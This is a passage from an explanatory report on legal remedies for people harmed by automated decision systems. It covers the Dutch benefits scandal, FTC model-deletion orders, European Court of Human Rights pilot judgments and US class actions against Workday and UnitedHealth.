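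Winmill thought nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual, which seems generous because he had ruled against withholding the previous tool's booklet in 2016. He did hold the department in contempt in March 2025 for deciding by itself to postpone the new tool when federal pandemic funding brought extra conditions. By January 2026 the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare listed a final recommendation for a new assessment tool in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October, more than 14 years after the case began.

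The injunction protected people who had a decent budget in 2011, and did so for far longer than anyone planned. It offers less to people who joined later, because they have no earlier budget to return to. The delay also affected care providers, whose rates Idaho had raised partly to pay for changes that would accompany the new tool. In January 2026 officials set out an option to withdraw that money, which together with another reduction would cut the rates by 10 per cent from their September 2025 level.

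### The Dutch pause on collecting debts

A pause on debt collection seems safer than a dispute over budgets, because people don't have to do anything to benefit. The Netherlands paused collection for people affected by its childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A machine-learning model that scored risk had helped choose whom to check, but officials' harsh enforcement caused much of the harm. In 2021 the government promised victims compensation and stopped collecting tax and benefit debts from anyone who applied, until it had fully assessed their case.

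About 100,000 people got the pause in debt collection, and the assessments took years. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (van Dijk and Eerenberg, 2026), an exchange between an MP and the junior finance minister, explains what happened to the debts. The tax office kept sending new tax bills but sent no reminders or demands, because it wanted to give families some peace. Many people could reasonably have thought the bills could wait. But the government would cancel only debts from before 2021, and only for recognised victims. About half of those with a pause turned out not to be victims, so they still owed their older debts as well.

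Suppose a self-employed mother owed €1,500 in tax each year from 2021 to 2024 and paid none of it. She could have paid each year's bill at €125 a month. When the pause ended, she would owe €6,000, and the standard 12-month plan for tax debts would cost her €500 a month. Dutch News' *Families in tax office scandal "shocked" by repayment demands* (2026) quotes a victim, Helga de Vente, whose letter gave her a few weeks to pay everything at once. It also reports that interest had increased the debts, but the minister said the tax office charged no collection interest on them, even after the pause ended. The debts grew because new bills were added to them.

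Nobody knows how many people ended up worse off. The tax office removed the label that marked these families in its collection system, to stop treating them as a separate group, and now can't tell what they owe. The minister pointed out that some may eventually pay less, because the office can write off what remains after someone has paid what they can afford for a set period. However, those people still had to apply for a payment plan.

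The government limited the pause to debts from 2020 or earlier for people who applied after 1 March 2023. If it had set this limit from the start, the paused debts would have matched those it might later cancel. Regular statements would also have helped. Businesses with deferred Covid tax debts got one every quarter, but families did not because the government feared they would take it as a demand for payment. The minister considered cancelling the new debts but decided against it because it would be unfair to people who had kept paying.

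### Undoing the old decisions

Correcting a rule or retraining a model changes only future decisions. The old decisions remain in other databases, where people and other software keep relying on them without learning that the original system has improved. Michigan, for example, took money from people's wages and tax refunds based on its false fraud findings. A lender may have reported an unpaid debt to a credit bureau, and a landlord may have turned someone away because of the bureau's report.

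Fraud flags are especially persistent. The Dutch tax office kept a register of fraud suspicions, known as FSV, that listed some 270,000 people. People on it could be refused a payment plan or help with their debts, even if nobody had proved fraud. The country's data protection authority fined the tax ministry €3.7 million over the register in 2022.

Old decisions can also affect a new model. If a developer trains it on past cases labelled "fraud" and many of those labels are false, the model will learn to flag people who resemble those wrongly labelled before. The developer has to correct the false labels, or leave those cases out, before training the new model.

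A deployer can trace and reverse the decisions as follows:

1. **Preserve the old system.** Keep a working copy of the software, its settings, the data it used and its logs. Without them, nobody may be able to tell which decisions the fault affected.
2. **List the affected decisions.** Search by software version, date and the particular defect. If the defect was a missing income field, start with every case where that field was empty.
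3. **Stop the consequences for everyone on the list.** Halt collection, deductions and referrals before re-deciding anything, and tell people which payments they still have to make.
4. **Decide the cases again.** Where nobody can say for certain what a sound model would have decided, the deployer may have to give people the benefit of the doubt.
5. **Follow the data out.** Check outgoing files, contracts and payment records for everyone who received the decision, including debt buyers and other government offices. Ask each of them who they passed it to.
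6. **Send corrections and get written confirmation.** Ask recipients to reverse what they did because of the decision as well as correcting the record. A housing office that stopped someone's rent support should restore it from the date it stopped.
7. **Return the money and write to the person.** The letter should state plainly that the decision was wrong, so that they can show it to a bank or landlord the deployer doesn't know about.
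8. **Check a random sample.** Look up several hundred people in the recipients' records, because the deployer's own files can be clean while a credit bureau still lists the debt.

Small failure rates add up when a decision has been sent to several organisations. If it went to five, and each correction independently had a 95 per cent chance of working, all five records would be right for only 77 per cent of people. Among 34,000 people, about 7,700 would still have at least one wrong record.

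The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the United States, a lender that learns it gave a credit bureau false information must promptly correct it. But neither rule makes a bank reconsider a mortgage it refused before the correction.

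A government can avoid some of the work of tracing harm by cancelling whole categories of debt. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) reported that nearly €350 million of the debts cancelled for victims of the Dutch child benefits scandal were owed to the student finance agency, slightly more than the €326 million owed to the tax, benefits and customs authorities. Victims didn't have to show that the scandal had caused each debt, and the Dutch benefits agency's guidance, Dienst Toeslagen's *Waiver of public debts*, says they don't need to apply. This costs more than cancelling only the debts that the false accusations caused, but it also helps people who could never have proved the connection.

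### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete both data and the models they built with it. If a company deleted only the data, it would keep most of what it gained, because a trained model still works without its training data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it led users to believe that it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses. The 2021 settlement required it to delete the deactivated users' photos, along with the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. The company had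 already closed the app and said its newest model used none of the photos, so the deletions probably hurt it much less than one would expect from the order.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside vendors to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC's 2023 complaint describes thousands of false matches, after which employees followed customers, searched them or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Such an order might not cover a vendor's general model trained on other people's faces.

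Deletion is a fairly good remedy for Everalbum's users, because the company had wronged them by keeping and using their photos. For Rite Aid's customers, it stops old images from triggering more false alerts, which matters to anyone wrongly on the list, but it does nothing for the girl who has already been searched. Neither settlement paid the people affected. In a benefits case, deletion would achieve even less, because a false debt stays in the collection system after the software that created it is deleted.

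Deletion can also destroy evidence. A customer whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly accused might need the stored image and the match record to prove what happened. A regulator could require the company to leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian until people have had time to find out that they were harmed and sue. The case for keeping a copy is weaker for photos like Everalbum's, because the company's keeping them was part of the wrong.

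## Pilot judgments: one case that decides for thousands

In a pilot judgment, the European Court of Human Rights decides one representative case and orders the state to fix the problem for everyone it affects. The Court first used one in 2004. Without such an order, a state that loses can pay the applicant without fixing the cause, and thousands of other people then apply with the same complaint. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem, because the department could go on collecting other people's debts after the tribunal cancelled one person's.

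Unlike the members of a class action, the other people affected are not parties to the case, and the judgment itself awards them no money. They have to rely on whatever scheme the state sets up afterwards.

### How the procedure works

The Court developed the procedure case by case and wrote it into its own rules in 2011, as Rule 61. Under the text in the European Court of Human Rights' *Pilot-judgment procedure* (2011), a case goes through these steps:

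1. The judges choose a case whose facts reveal a structural or systemic problem. The problem must have led to similar applications, or be capable of leading to them, so the Court doesn't have to wait for thousands to arrive. It can act on its own initiative or at a party's request, but it must ask both sides whether the case is suitable. The chosen case gets priority.
2. They name the problem. In a case against Ukraine, for example, it was the state's repeated failure to pay on time what its own courts had ordered.
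3. They state what type of measures the country must take. They put this in the operative part, the list of binding orders at the end of a judgment.
4. They can set a deadline. Past deadlines have mostly been between six months and two years, counted from the day the judgment becomes final.
5. They can adjourn, or "freeze", similar applications while the state works on the repair. The Court has to tell the applicants, and it can take up a frozen case again at any time if the proper administration of justice requires it.
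6. They close the procedure or resume the frozen cases. If the state has created a remedy that looks effective, the Court normally sends the applicants home to use it. If the state hasn't complied, the Court resumes their cases, "subject to any decision to the contrary".

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, supervises what the state does.

Rule 61 also makes it harder for a state to end a test case by satisfying one claimant, as the Australian department did over Robodebt. A state that settles a pilot case with the applicant must also declare how it will carry out the general measures (the changes it owes to everyone affected) and what redress it will give other victims. It can still settle quietly before the Court picks a pilot case. Ukraine did this in 2001 with the first people who complained about its unpaid court judgments, and the underlying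 problem remained.

### What the judgments produced

The first pilot judgment, *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), concerned property that Polish citizens had to abandon when the country's eastern border moved after the Second World War. Poland had promised them compensation but had no working system for providing it. The Court estimated that this affected about 80,000 people.

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation to which the Court belongs, describes the law that Poland passed a year later in its factsheet *Execution of the Pilot Judgments* (2026). Claimants could receive up to 20 per cent of the original property's indexed value, either in cash or as credit towards state property at auction. More than 19,000 claimants benefited, about a quarter of the Court's estimate. The central data system for processing claims became fully operational only in 2008, the last year in which people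 could apply. The Court closed the procedure that year.

*Kurić v. Slovenia* (2012) is closer to the harm an AI decision system can do, because it began with an administrative change to a register. After independence in 1991, Slovenia removed 25,671 people from its list of permanent residents. They came from other parts of the former Yugoslavia and had either missed the deadline to apply for citizenship or applied unsuccessfully. In 2009, more than half of them still had no regular status. The European Court of Human Rights gave Slovenia a year to set up a compensation scheme. Slovenia asked for another year, and the Court refused twice, according to its own list of these cases, *Pilot Judgments* (2023). The scheme opened in June 2014, almost exactly a year after the deadline.

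The scheme paid €50 for each complete month of erasure, or €6,000 for ten years. People could claim more under the ordinary law of damages. By February 2016, officials had decided 7,081 of the 7,268 claims, or 97 per cent. That was fast, but there were only 28 per cent as many claims as people erased. The Court closed the procedure that October because it was satisfied with what the scheme offered people who had since regularised their status.

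*Torreggiani v. Italy* (2013) concerned overcrowded prisons. Compensation alone wouldn't have been enough because the harm was still going on. Italy made more use of house arrest, released more prisoners early and reduced its penalties for minor drug offences. From December 2013, prisoners could ask a judge to order a transfer. From June 2014, they could get one day off their sentence for every ten days they had spent in overcrowded conditions, while people already released could claim €8 for each of those days. According to the Council of Europe's factsheet, which draws on what states report, Italy stopped holding prisoners in cells with less than three square metres per person in May 2014.

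*Ümmühan Kaplan v. Turkey* (2012) began with a land dispute that the applicant's father took to court in 1970. About 2,700 similar complaints about slow Turkish courts were pending in Strasbourg. In January 2013 Turkey passed a law creating a compensation commission, with nine months to decide a claim and another three for payment. That March, the Court ruled that applicants had to go to the commission first, even though they had applied to Strasbourg before it existed.

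Parliament had adopted the law only 11 weeks earlier, so the judges were mostly approving its design. They said they might reconsider in light of the commission's decisions, and that the state would then have to prove that the remedy worked. Romania's experience justifies this caution. In 2014 the Court approved, in principle, a Romanian law on returning property that the communist regime had taken. In 2022, 12 years after the pilot judgment against Romania, it found that the system still wasn't fully effective.

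One of the quickest repairs was in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the state had fallen behind on a scheme to repay people's old foreign-currency savings through government bonds. In November 2009 the Court gave it six months to issue the bonds, pay the overdue instalments and provide for interest if it paid late again. The state paid in July 2010, within the deadline, and the Court closed the procedure that November. The judges could give precise orders because the state had already accepted the debts and decided how to pay them.

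### Ukraine and the 12,143 applications

*Ivanov v. Ukraine* (2009) also concerned money that the state plainly owed. Yuriy Ivanov, an army veteran, had won judgments for arrears due on his retirement, but the authorities had not paid in time. The Court had already found the same violation in over 300 Ukrainian cases, and about 1,400 more were pending. It gave Ukraine a year to create an effective remedy and to provide redress to applicants already waiting in Strasbourg. If Ukraine failed, the Court warned, it would have "no choice" but to resume the frozen cases.

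*Case of Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights judgment that ended this approach, describes what happened next. The Court extended the deadline by six months, refused a further extension and resumed the cases in February 2012. That June, Ukraine passed a law under which the treasury would pay when another public body didn't, but only up to a limit in each year's budget. A Ukrainian human rights group calculated that the money set aside for 2015 covered 1 per cent of the debt. Officials couldn't say how many unpaid judgments there were, because the country had no unified register of court decisions.

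The Court, meanwhile, was awarding successful applicants €2,000 each in large batches. Ukraine pointed out that this was often more than the original debt, in a country where the average monthly pension was about €72. Around 120,000 people were waiting for payment under the 2012 law, and the state owed them about €89 million, or roughly €740 each. If all of them had gone to Strasbourg and won €2,000, the awards would have cost €240 million, nearly three times the debts. The prospect of these awards attracted more applicants but did not get the state to pay people on time, even though that would have been much cheaper. Between July 2012 and October 2017 the Court disposed of 14,430 of these cases, but it still had 12,143 left, and over 200 new ones were arriving each month.

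On 12 October 2017, in *Burmych v. Ukraine*, the Grand Chamber voted ten to seven to strike all 12,143 applications off the Court's list and pass them to the Committee of Ministers.

The majority's practical reason was workload. The Ukrainian cases made up almost a third of all the repetitive applications pending. More than 27,000 other applications, which raised new issues including serious abuses, were also waiting. Some 6,000 decisions in favour of Ukrainian applicants had brought no apparent progress in fixing the underlying problem. The judges feared that the Court was becoming part of Ukraine's own system for enforcing judgments.

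They also argued on principle that the Court had finished its job in 2009, when it settled the legal question and told Ukraine what kind of remedy to provide. They saw the rest as a financial and political matter for Ukraine and the Committee. The 12,143 applicants were still victims with a right to redress, but they would have to get it through the *Ivanov* judgment instead of new judgments of their own. The foreword to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2017* defended this as "shared responsibility", because a country has to address a problem at home before an international court does.

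The seven dissenters called the ruling "a matter of judicial policy only". No judge had examined the facts of the 12,143 cases, and nobody had told the parties that the Court might drop their cases. The Court hadn't consulted the Committee either. The dissenters objected to moving people's claims from a court to a political body in which the accused state takes part. Three of the five lead applicants were victims of the Chernobyl disaster who had already won in Ukraine's courts.

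They also thought the Court had better options. Committees of three judges can decide repetitive cases quickly. The Committee of Ministers can take a state back to the Court under Article 46 § 4 of the Convention for refusing to obey a judgment, but it had never done this over *Ivanov*. Kindt (2017), a human rights researcher, criticised the majority for overlooking this power and warned that the ruling removed the pressure on Ukraine and rewarded it for not complying.

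The majority was probably right that a few thousand more awards wouldn't have fixed Ukraine's budget. But an award gave the individual applicant a binding decision and sometimes the money, though many people who had won in Strasbourg wrote back to say that Ukraine still hadn't paid.

The Council of Europe's notice *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (November 2017) sent the applicants back to the Ukrainian government, telling them to write to its representative at the Ministry of Justice. The Council's own department for carrying out judgments would not process their letters. By June 2019, the authorities had enforced 1,350 judgments and paid 11 per cent of the applicants, according to *Burmych v. Ukraine two years later* (Glas, 2019).

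The Court had said it might re-examine the cases within two years. Glas, a legal scholar, thought restoring them would help the applicants but doubted it would make Ukraine act. In her view, the country still had no overall plan and needed expert advice more than another judgment. According to a document from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2023), the Committee of Ministers had deeply regretted in eight formal resolutions that Ukraine's measures were "far from sufficient".

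### Objections to pilot judgments

The Convention doesn't mention pilot judgments. The Court based them on Article 46, in which states promise to abide by final judgments in cases to which they are parties. In *Broniowski* it read that promise as a duty to pay the applicant and also fix the underlying problem. A critic can fairly say that the Court stretched a promise about one case to cover 80,000 people, and then confirmed this power in its own rules. ECHR Blog's *Pilot Judgment Procedure Included in Rules of Court* (2011) acknowledged that the procedure had "for a long time lacked a clear legal basis".

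The main reply to this objection is that the states have accepted the procedure. At a conference in 2010 they asked the Court to set clear standards for it, and in a later declaration they welcomed its continued use. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative (2012), a legal advocacy group, only Italy had challenged its legal basis. Italy later carried out the *Torreggiani* judgment. The objection could become more serious if a government wanted a reason to disobey.

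Freezing the other cases is harder to defend, because someone with a good case can wait years while the government negotiates over somebody else's. The dissenters in *Burmych* said that governments are "extremely keen" on pilot judgments and the freeze that comes with them.

The Court doesn't have to freeze similar cases, however. In March 2015 it ordered Hungary to plan remedies for its overcrowded prisons but kept similar cases moving, partly to remind the government of its obligations. The number pending rose from about 450 to more than 6,800. The Court suspended the cases only after Hungary passed a law in October 2016. A year later, it accepted the new remedies. We can't be sure that keeping the cases moving led Hungary to act, and it certainly made a lot of work for the Court. But it gave Hungary a reason to hurry that a country with frozen cases lacks.

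A pilot judgment can also leave people with less than they would have won alone. After a 2015 judgment about slow Polish courts, the government offered waiting applicants an average of 50 to 60 per cent of what the Court would have awarded if Poland had provided no remedy. Applicants settled in 270 cases. In another 130 they refused or didn't comment, and the Court struck out their cases on the same terms. Members of an opt-out class action can leave and sue for themselves, but these applicants couldn't. The Court argued that its main task is to secure respect for human rights, not to compensate every loss exactly. That is reasonable for an international court with tens of thousands of cases, provided somebody else compensates the larger losses.

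A pilot judgment depends on the state's willingness to act. In 2010 the Court gave the United Kingdom six months to propose changes to its ban on voting by prisoners, five years after first ruling against the ban. It put off some 2,000 similar applications more than once, then decided in September 2013 to process them. A government that is embarrassed by a problem may welcome an outside order to fix it, but one that thinks its policy is right, or popular, can wait. The Committee of Ministers can refer a state's failure to comply to the Court under Article 46 § 4 by a two-thirds vote, but if the Court rules against the state, it only sends the case back to the Committee.

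Any court that gives orders to a government has some version of this problem. But a national court can sometimes hold officials in contempt, as the federal judge in Idaho did over the delayed disability budgets, while the court in Strasbourg has no such power.

### A hypothetical pilot judgment on automated debts

No pilot judgment on the Court's 2023 list or in the Council of Europe's June 2026 factsheet concerns an automated decision system. The subjects include prisons, slow courts, lost property, unpaid judgments and, most recently, toxic waste in southern Italy. Neither list is complete, so both may omit a case that does.

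Rule 61 would nevertheless suit a scheme like Robodebt. Imagine that a European state has raised debts against 400,000 people by averaging their annual income. One of them has lost in the national courts and gone to Strasbourg. The Court has found that the state violated her rights to property and to an effective remedy. The operative part below is hypothetical and loosely follows the one in *Ivanov*. All its deadlines run from the day the judgment becomes final.

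*The Court:*

1. *Holds* that the violations result from a systemic problem: the benefits agency collects debts that its software has calculated by averaging annual income, and no national remedy corrects them for everyone affected.
2. *Holds* that the State must stop raising such debts immediately and suspend collection of existing ones within one month.
3. *Holds* that the State must, within three months, secure a copy of the software and its records, and list every debt that relies on averaging, with the amounts claimed and collected.
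4. *Holds* that the State must, within nine months, recalculate each debt from actual earnings, or cancel it if the agency cannot establish them, and refund any excess with interest, without requiring an application.
5. *Holds* that the State must, within 12 months, open a free procedure for claiming further losses before a body independent of the agency, and set aside enough money to pay the claims.
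6. *Holds* that the State must publish quarterly figures on cancelled debts, refunds and people it has not yet found, and have an independent body check them.
7. *Decides* to adjourn new applications about the same problem for 12 months, to continue with those it has already notified to the State, and to resume the others if the State misses any of these deadlines.

The list in point 3 and the money in point 5 are there because Ukraine had neither. In *Ivanov* the Court ordered an "effective domestic remedy or combination of such remedies" and left the rest to the government. Point 7 draws on a 2023 judgment on the independence of Polish judges, in which the Court paused only the cases it hadn't yet notified to the Polish government.

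The Court has given orders this detailed in other cases, though the state might complain that they take away its freedom to choose how to comply. It was specific about Bosnia's bonds and interest, and in the toxic waste case, *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, it required independent monitoring and a public information platform.

An order like this has a good chance of working if one agency holds the records and there are no new victims once the agency stops averaging. Ukraine's problem kept growing because the state had granted social benefits without budgeting for them, so people kept winning judgments it couldn't pay. Robodebt was large but finite, and the government was able to repay nearly everything it had collected once it gave up defending the scheme. The government's attitude would matter more than the wording of the judgment, because ministers who still believed the debts were genuine could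 dispute every recalculation and let the deadlines pass.

Point 4 would be the weak part if the system were a learned model, because the agency might have nothing equivalent to actual earnings for correcting each decision. The Court would have to order the state either to have people decide the cases again or to cancel the doubtful decisions. Either order would be more open to dispute than an order to redo a calculation.

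A pilot judgment would also probably come too late to stop the scheme. Applicants normally have to try the national courts first, and Strasbourg is slow. The *Kurić* applicants went to the Court in 2006, won in 2012 and could claim under the new compensation scheme from 2014. Robodebt lasted a little over four years. National courts would have to stop the software, and Strasbourg could deal with any refunds and compensation the state still owed.

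Pilot judgments bind states, not companies. If a bank's scoring model wrongly turned down thousands of people, they could complain in Strasbourg only about the state, perhaps for failing to protect them by law. The Court might tell the state to change the law, but it couldn't order the bank to pay. When the deployer is a public agency, the state must answer for the decisions even if a private vendor wrote the software.

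## Class actions and what courts require of them

A class action can target a private company and compensate every member of the group, while a pilot judgment can do neither. But a judge must first agree to treat the claims as one, a step American lawyers call certification. If the judge refuses, the people who sued can usually continue only for themselves, and a handful of claims worth a few hundred dollars each puts little pressure on a large company.

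### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in the US federal courts. Suppose a company's software has scored 50,000 people who applied to rent a home, and three of them sue because they believe the score is biased. They have to show that:

- there are too many people for everyone to join the lawsuit individually (numerosity);
- the claims share a question of law or fact, such as whether the score is biased (commonality);
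- their own claims resemble everyone else's (typicality), so someone whom the landlord turned down for forging a payslip would be a poor choice;
- they and their lawyers will represent the others well (adequacy).

The three also have to fit their case into one of the rule's categories. Rule 23(b)(2) covers requests for a court order. The defendant must have treated the whole class the same way, so that one order would be right for everyone. Members have no right to opt out. Rule 23(b)(3) is the usual route to damages. Common questions must "predominate" over individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Members get notice and can opt out.

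The judge decides whether common questions predominate by considering how the trial would go, not by counting the questions. Common questions predominate if the trial would be almost entirely about whether the score is biased and a spreadsheet could then calculate what the company owes each person, but not if the court would still need 50,000 hearings to find out why each landlord said no.

### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

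The leading case on commonality is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Betty Dukes and other women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees, alleging that Wal-Mart paid women less than men and promoted them less often. Wal-Mart's written policy banned sex discrimination, but the company left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers in some 3,400 stores. The women argued that this discretion let managers' bias affect pay everywhere.

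The Court held, by five votes to four, that the women hadn't shown commonality. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the claims must depend on a common contention whose truth or falsity would settle a central issue for everyone "in one stroke". Shared questions weren't enough, since any group can list some. The women needed "some glue" to hold together the reasons for millions of separate decisions. One manager might have been prejudiced and another not, so no trial could give all the women the same answer about why they had lost out. The dissenters thought that unguided discretion was itself a common practice, and pointed to evidence that women earned less than men in every region.

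The Court also said that if an employer gives applicants a biased test, everyone the test may have harmed can sue as a class. Wal-Mart had no such test, but software that screens applicants is very similar to one. *Dukes* is therefore more useful to people harmed by AI decision systems than its result suggests, as long as the decisions actually depended on the software. A company that gives its managers a score and lets each of them decide whether to use it looks more like Wal-Mart.

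### Workday and the job applicants

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. Some rejections arrived within an hour or outside business hours. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's AI features discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether they do.

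Workday's first defence was that it's a vendor and its customers do the hiring. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. That July, after Mobley added detail, she let him continue on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegate to its software the job of rejecting applicants. A vendor would not be liable for software that merely applied an employer's own cut-off, as a spreadsheet does.

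In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. She held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. If these rulings stand, applicants can sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers. They would also have far more data, because a single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a bias.

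Claims under the federal age discrimination law follow a separate, opt-in procedure called a collective action. Its members must be "similarly situated", and at first the judge asks only whether this is plausible. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the applicants had pointed to a "unified policy", namely that Workday's AI rated them against one another or filtered them out. She quoted the passage in *Dukes* about biased tests.

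Workday objected that customers can switch the AI features off. Lin replied that the group included only people whose applications had gone through those features. Workday also said the effects would vary between employers. She answered that this happens in nearly every large discrimination case, and that statistics can still prove the overall effect. The applicants' differing qualifications might affect their damages, but not whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40.

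Notifying the applicants was harder. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that notice might invite hundreds of millions of claims. Judge Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason to withhold notice. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) required the plaintiffs to pay for notices on social media and did not let them use Workday's platform. Applicants had to type in the names of the employers they had applied to, and an administrator checked these against Workday's list of customers that used the AI features. The court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* explains that applicants were not given a list to choose from because it would have revealed Workday's customers.

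Anyone who passed this check then got a warning that those employers would learn their name, which must have deterred some people who were still looking for work. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined, which is about 0.15 per cent of those eligible if there were only ten million.

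On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide opt-out classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings by the news site Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions.

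The point about the three features is fair, but Lin could deal with it by dividing the applicants into a subclass for each feature. Customers' settings are a more serious problem. The model is still one practice if the settings only change where a recruiter sees the score, but there may be hundreds of practices if they change how the model ranks people.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. If biased screening cut an older applicant's interviews from four per 100 applications to two, the failures would rise only from 96 to 98. A few applicants' experiences wouldn't reveal that difference, but data on many thousands of people would show it clearly.

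The plaintiffs don't seem to have that analysis, at least for age. According to Workday, their expert didn't study age because the data from Workday contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years might stand in for ages. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a legal news service's running record of the case, reports two other setbacks. In January 2026 Lin said evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", which bears on adequacy. In June a ruling held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias-testing data, so the company didn't have to hand it over. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers denied causing unreasonable delay and said they were in talks with possible co-counsel, including the AARP Foundation,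 the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans.

On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear Workday's motion to break up the age group and the dispute over the classes. The age claims also face a legal risk that better data wouldn't remove. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't sue under the federal age law over a practice's disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so a higher court could still reverse her after years of litigation.

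### UnitedHealth and the human reviewers

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, a model that uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, private plans through which older Americans can receive their government health benefits. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the model to cut off care in breach of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says the model is only a guide.

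If clinicians decide each case for themselves, the company has a version of Wal-Mart's defence. But according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the model's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, that leaves less than five hours either way. Reviewers with so little discretion would hardly count as independent decision-makers, so the model could still be a common practice.

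Internal records should show how seriously staff took that goal. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs won at least part of what they sought in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

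The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reported that Judge John Tunheim held in February 2025 that federal law displaced all of the plaintiffs' claims except two based on the insurance contract. Those two survived because the policy documents allegedly said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, and didn't mention AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The narrower case may be better suited to a class action. If every patient's documents contained the same promise, a court can decide whether the company broke it without asking whether each patient needed another week in a nursing home.

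The plaintiffs also describe a loss that all class members share. In their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that they paid premiums for a review they never got. On that theory, each member overpaid, whatever their medical condition. But the overpayment is probably far less than the nursing-home bills some families paid themselves, and many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

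On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not certified a class, almost three years after the case began. One plaintiff, William Hull, had died, and the lawyers asked in July to replace him with his executors.

The plaintiffs will also need a reliable way to identify whose care the model affected. In March 2026, another judge in the same district refused to certify a class of patients in a dispute with a different UnitedHealth company over HIV-prevention coverage. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reported that the patients' expert had tried to infer from billing data why doctors ordered certain tests, and that the judge didn't find this rigorous enough. That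 case didn't involve AI. For the plaintiffs here, a log of who received an nH Predict estimate and what happened next would be much better evidence than a similar inference from billing data.

### Which claims hold together

Whether a single model counts as a common practice depends on what the claimants say was wrong with it. The table below gives a rough idea of how some typical claims would fare.

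| Claim | Can a court decide fault for everyone at once? | Can it work out losses without individual hearings? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself is unlawful, as with Robodebt's income averaging | Yes, even though incomes differ | Mostly, because the deployer's records show what each person paid |
| A standard letter failed to explain the decision | Yes | Rarely, because some people would have lost the benefit anyway |
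| A hiring model puts older applicants at a disadvantage | Yes, if the same model screened them all and its scores affected the decisions | No, because most applicants would not have got the job |
| An insurer promised a doctor's decision and used a model instead | Yes, if the promise and the practice were the same for everyone | Perhaps for overpaid premiums, but not for the cost of care |
| A learned model misjudged particular people | Seldom, unless the errors share a cause | No |

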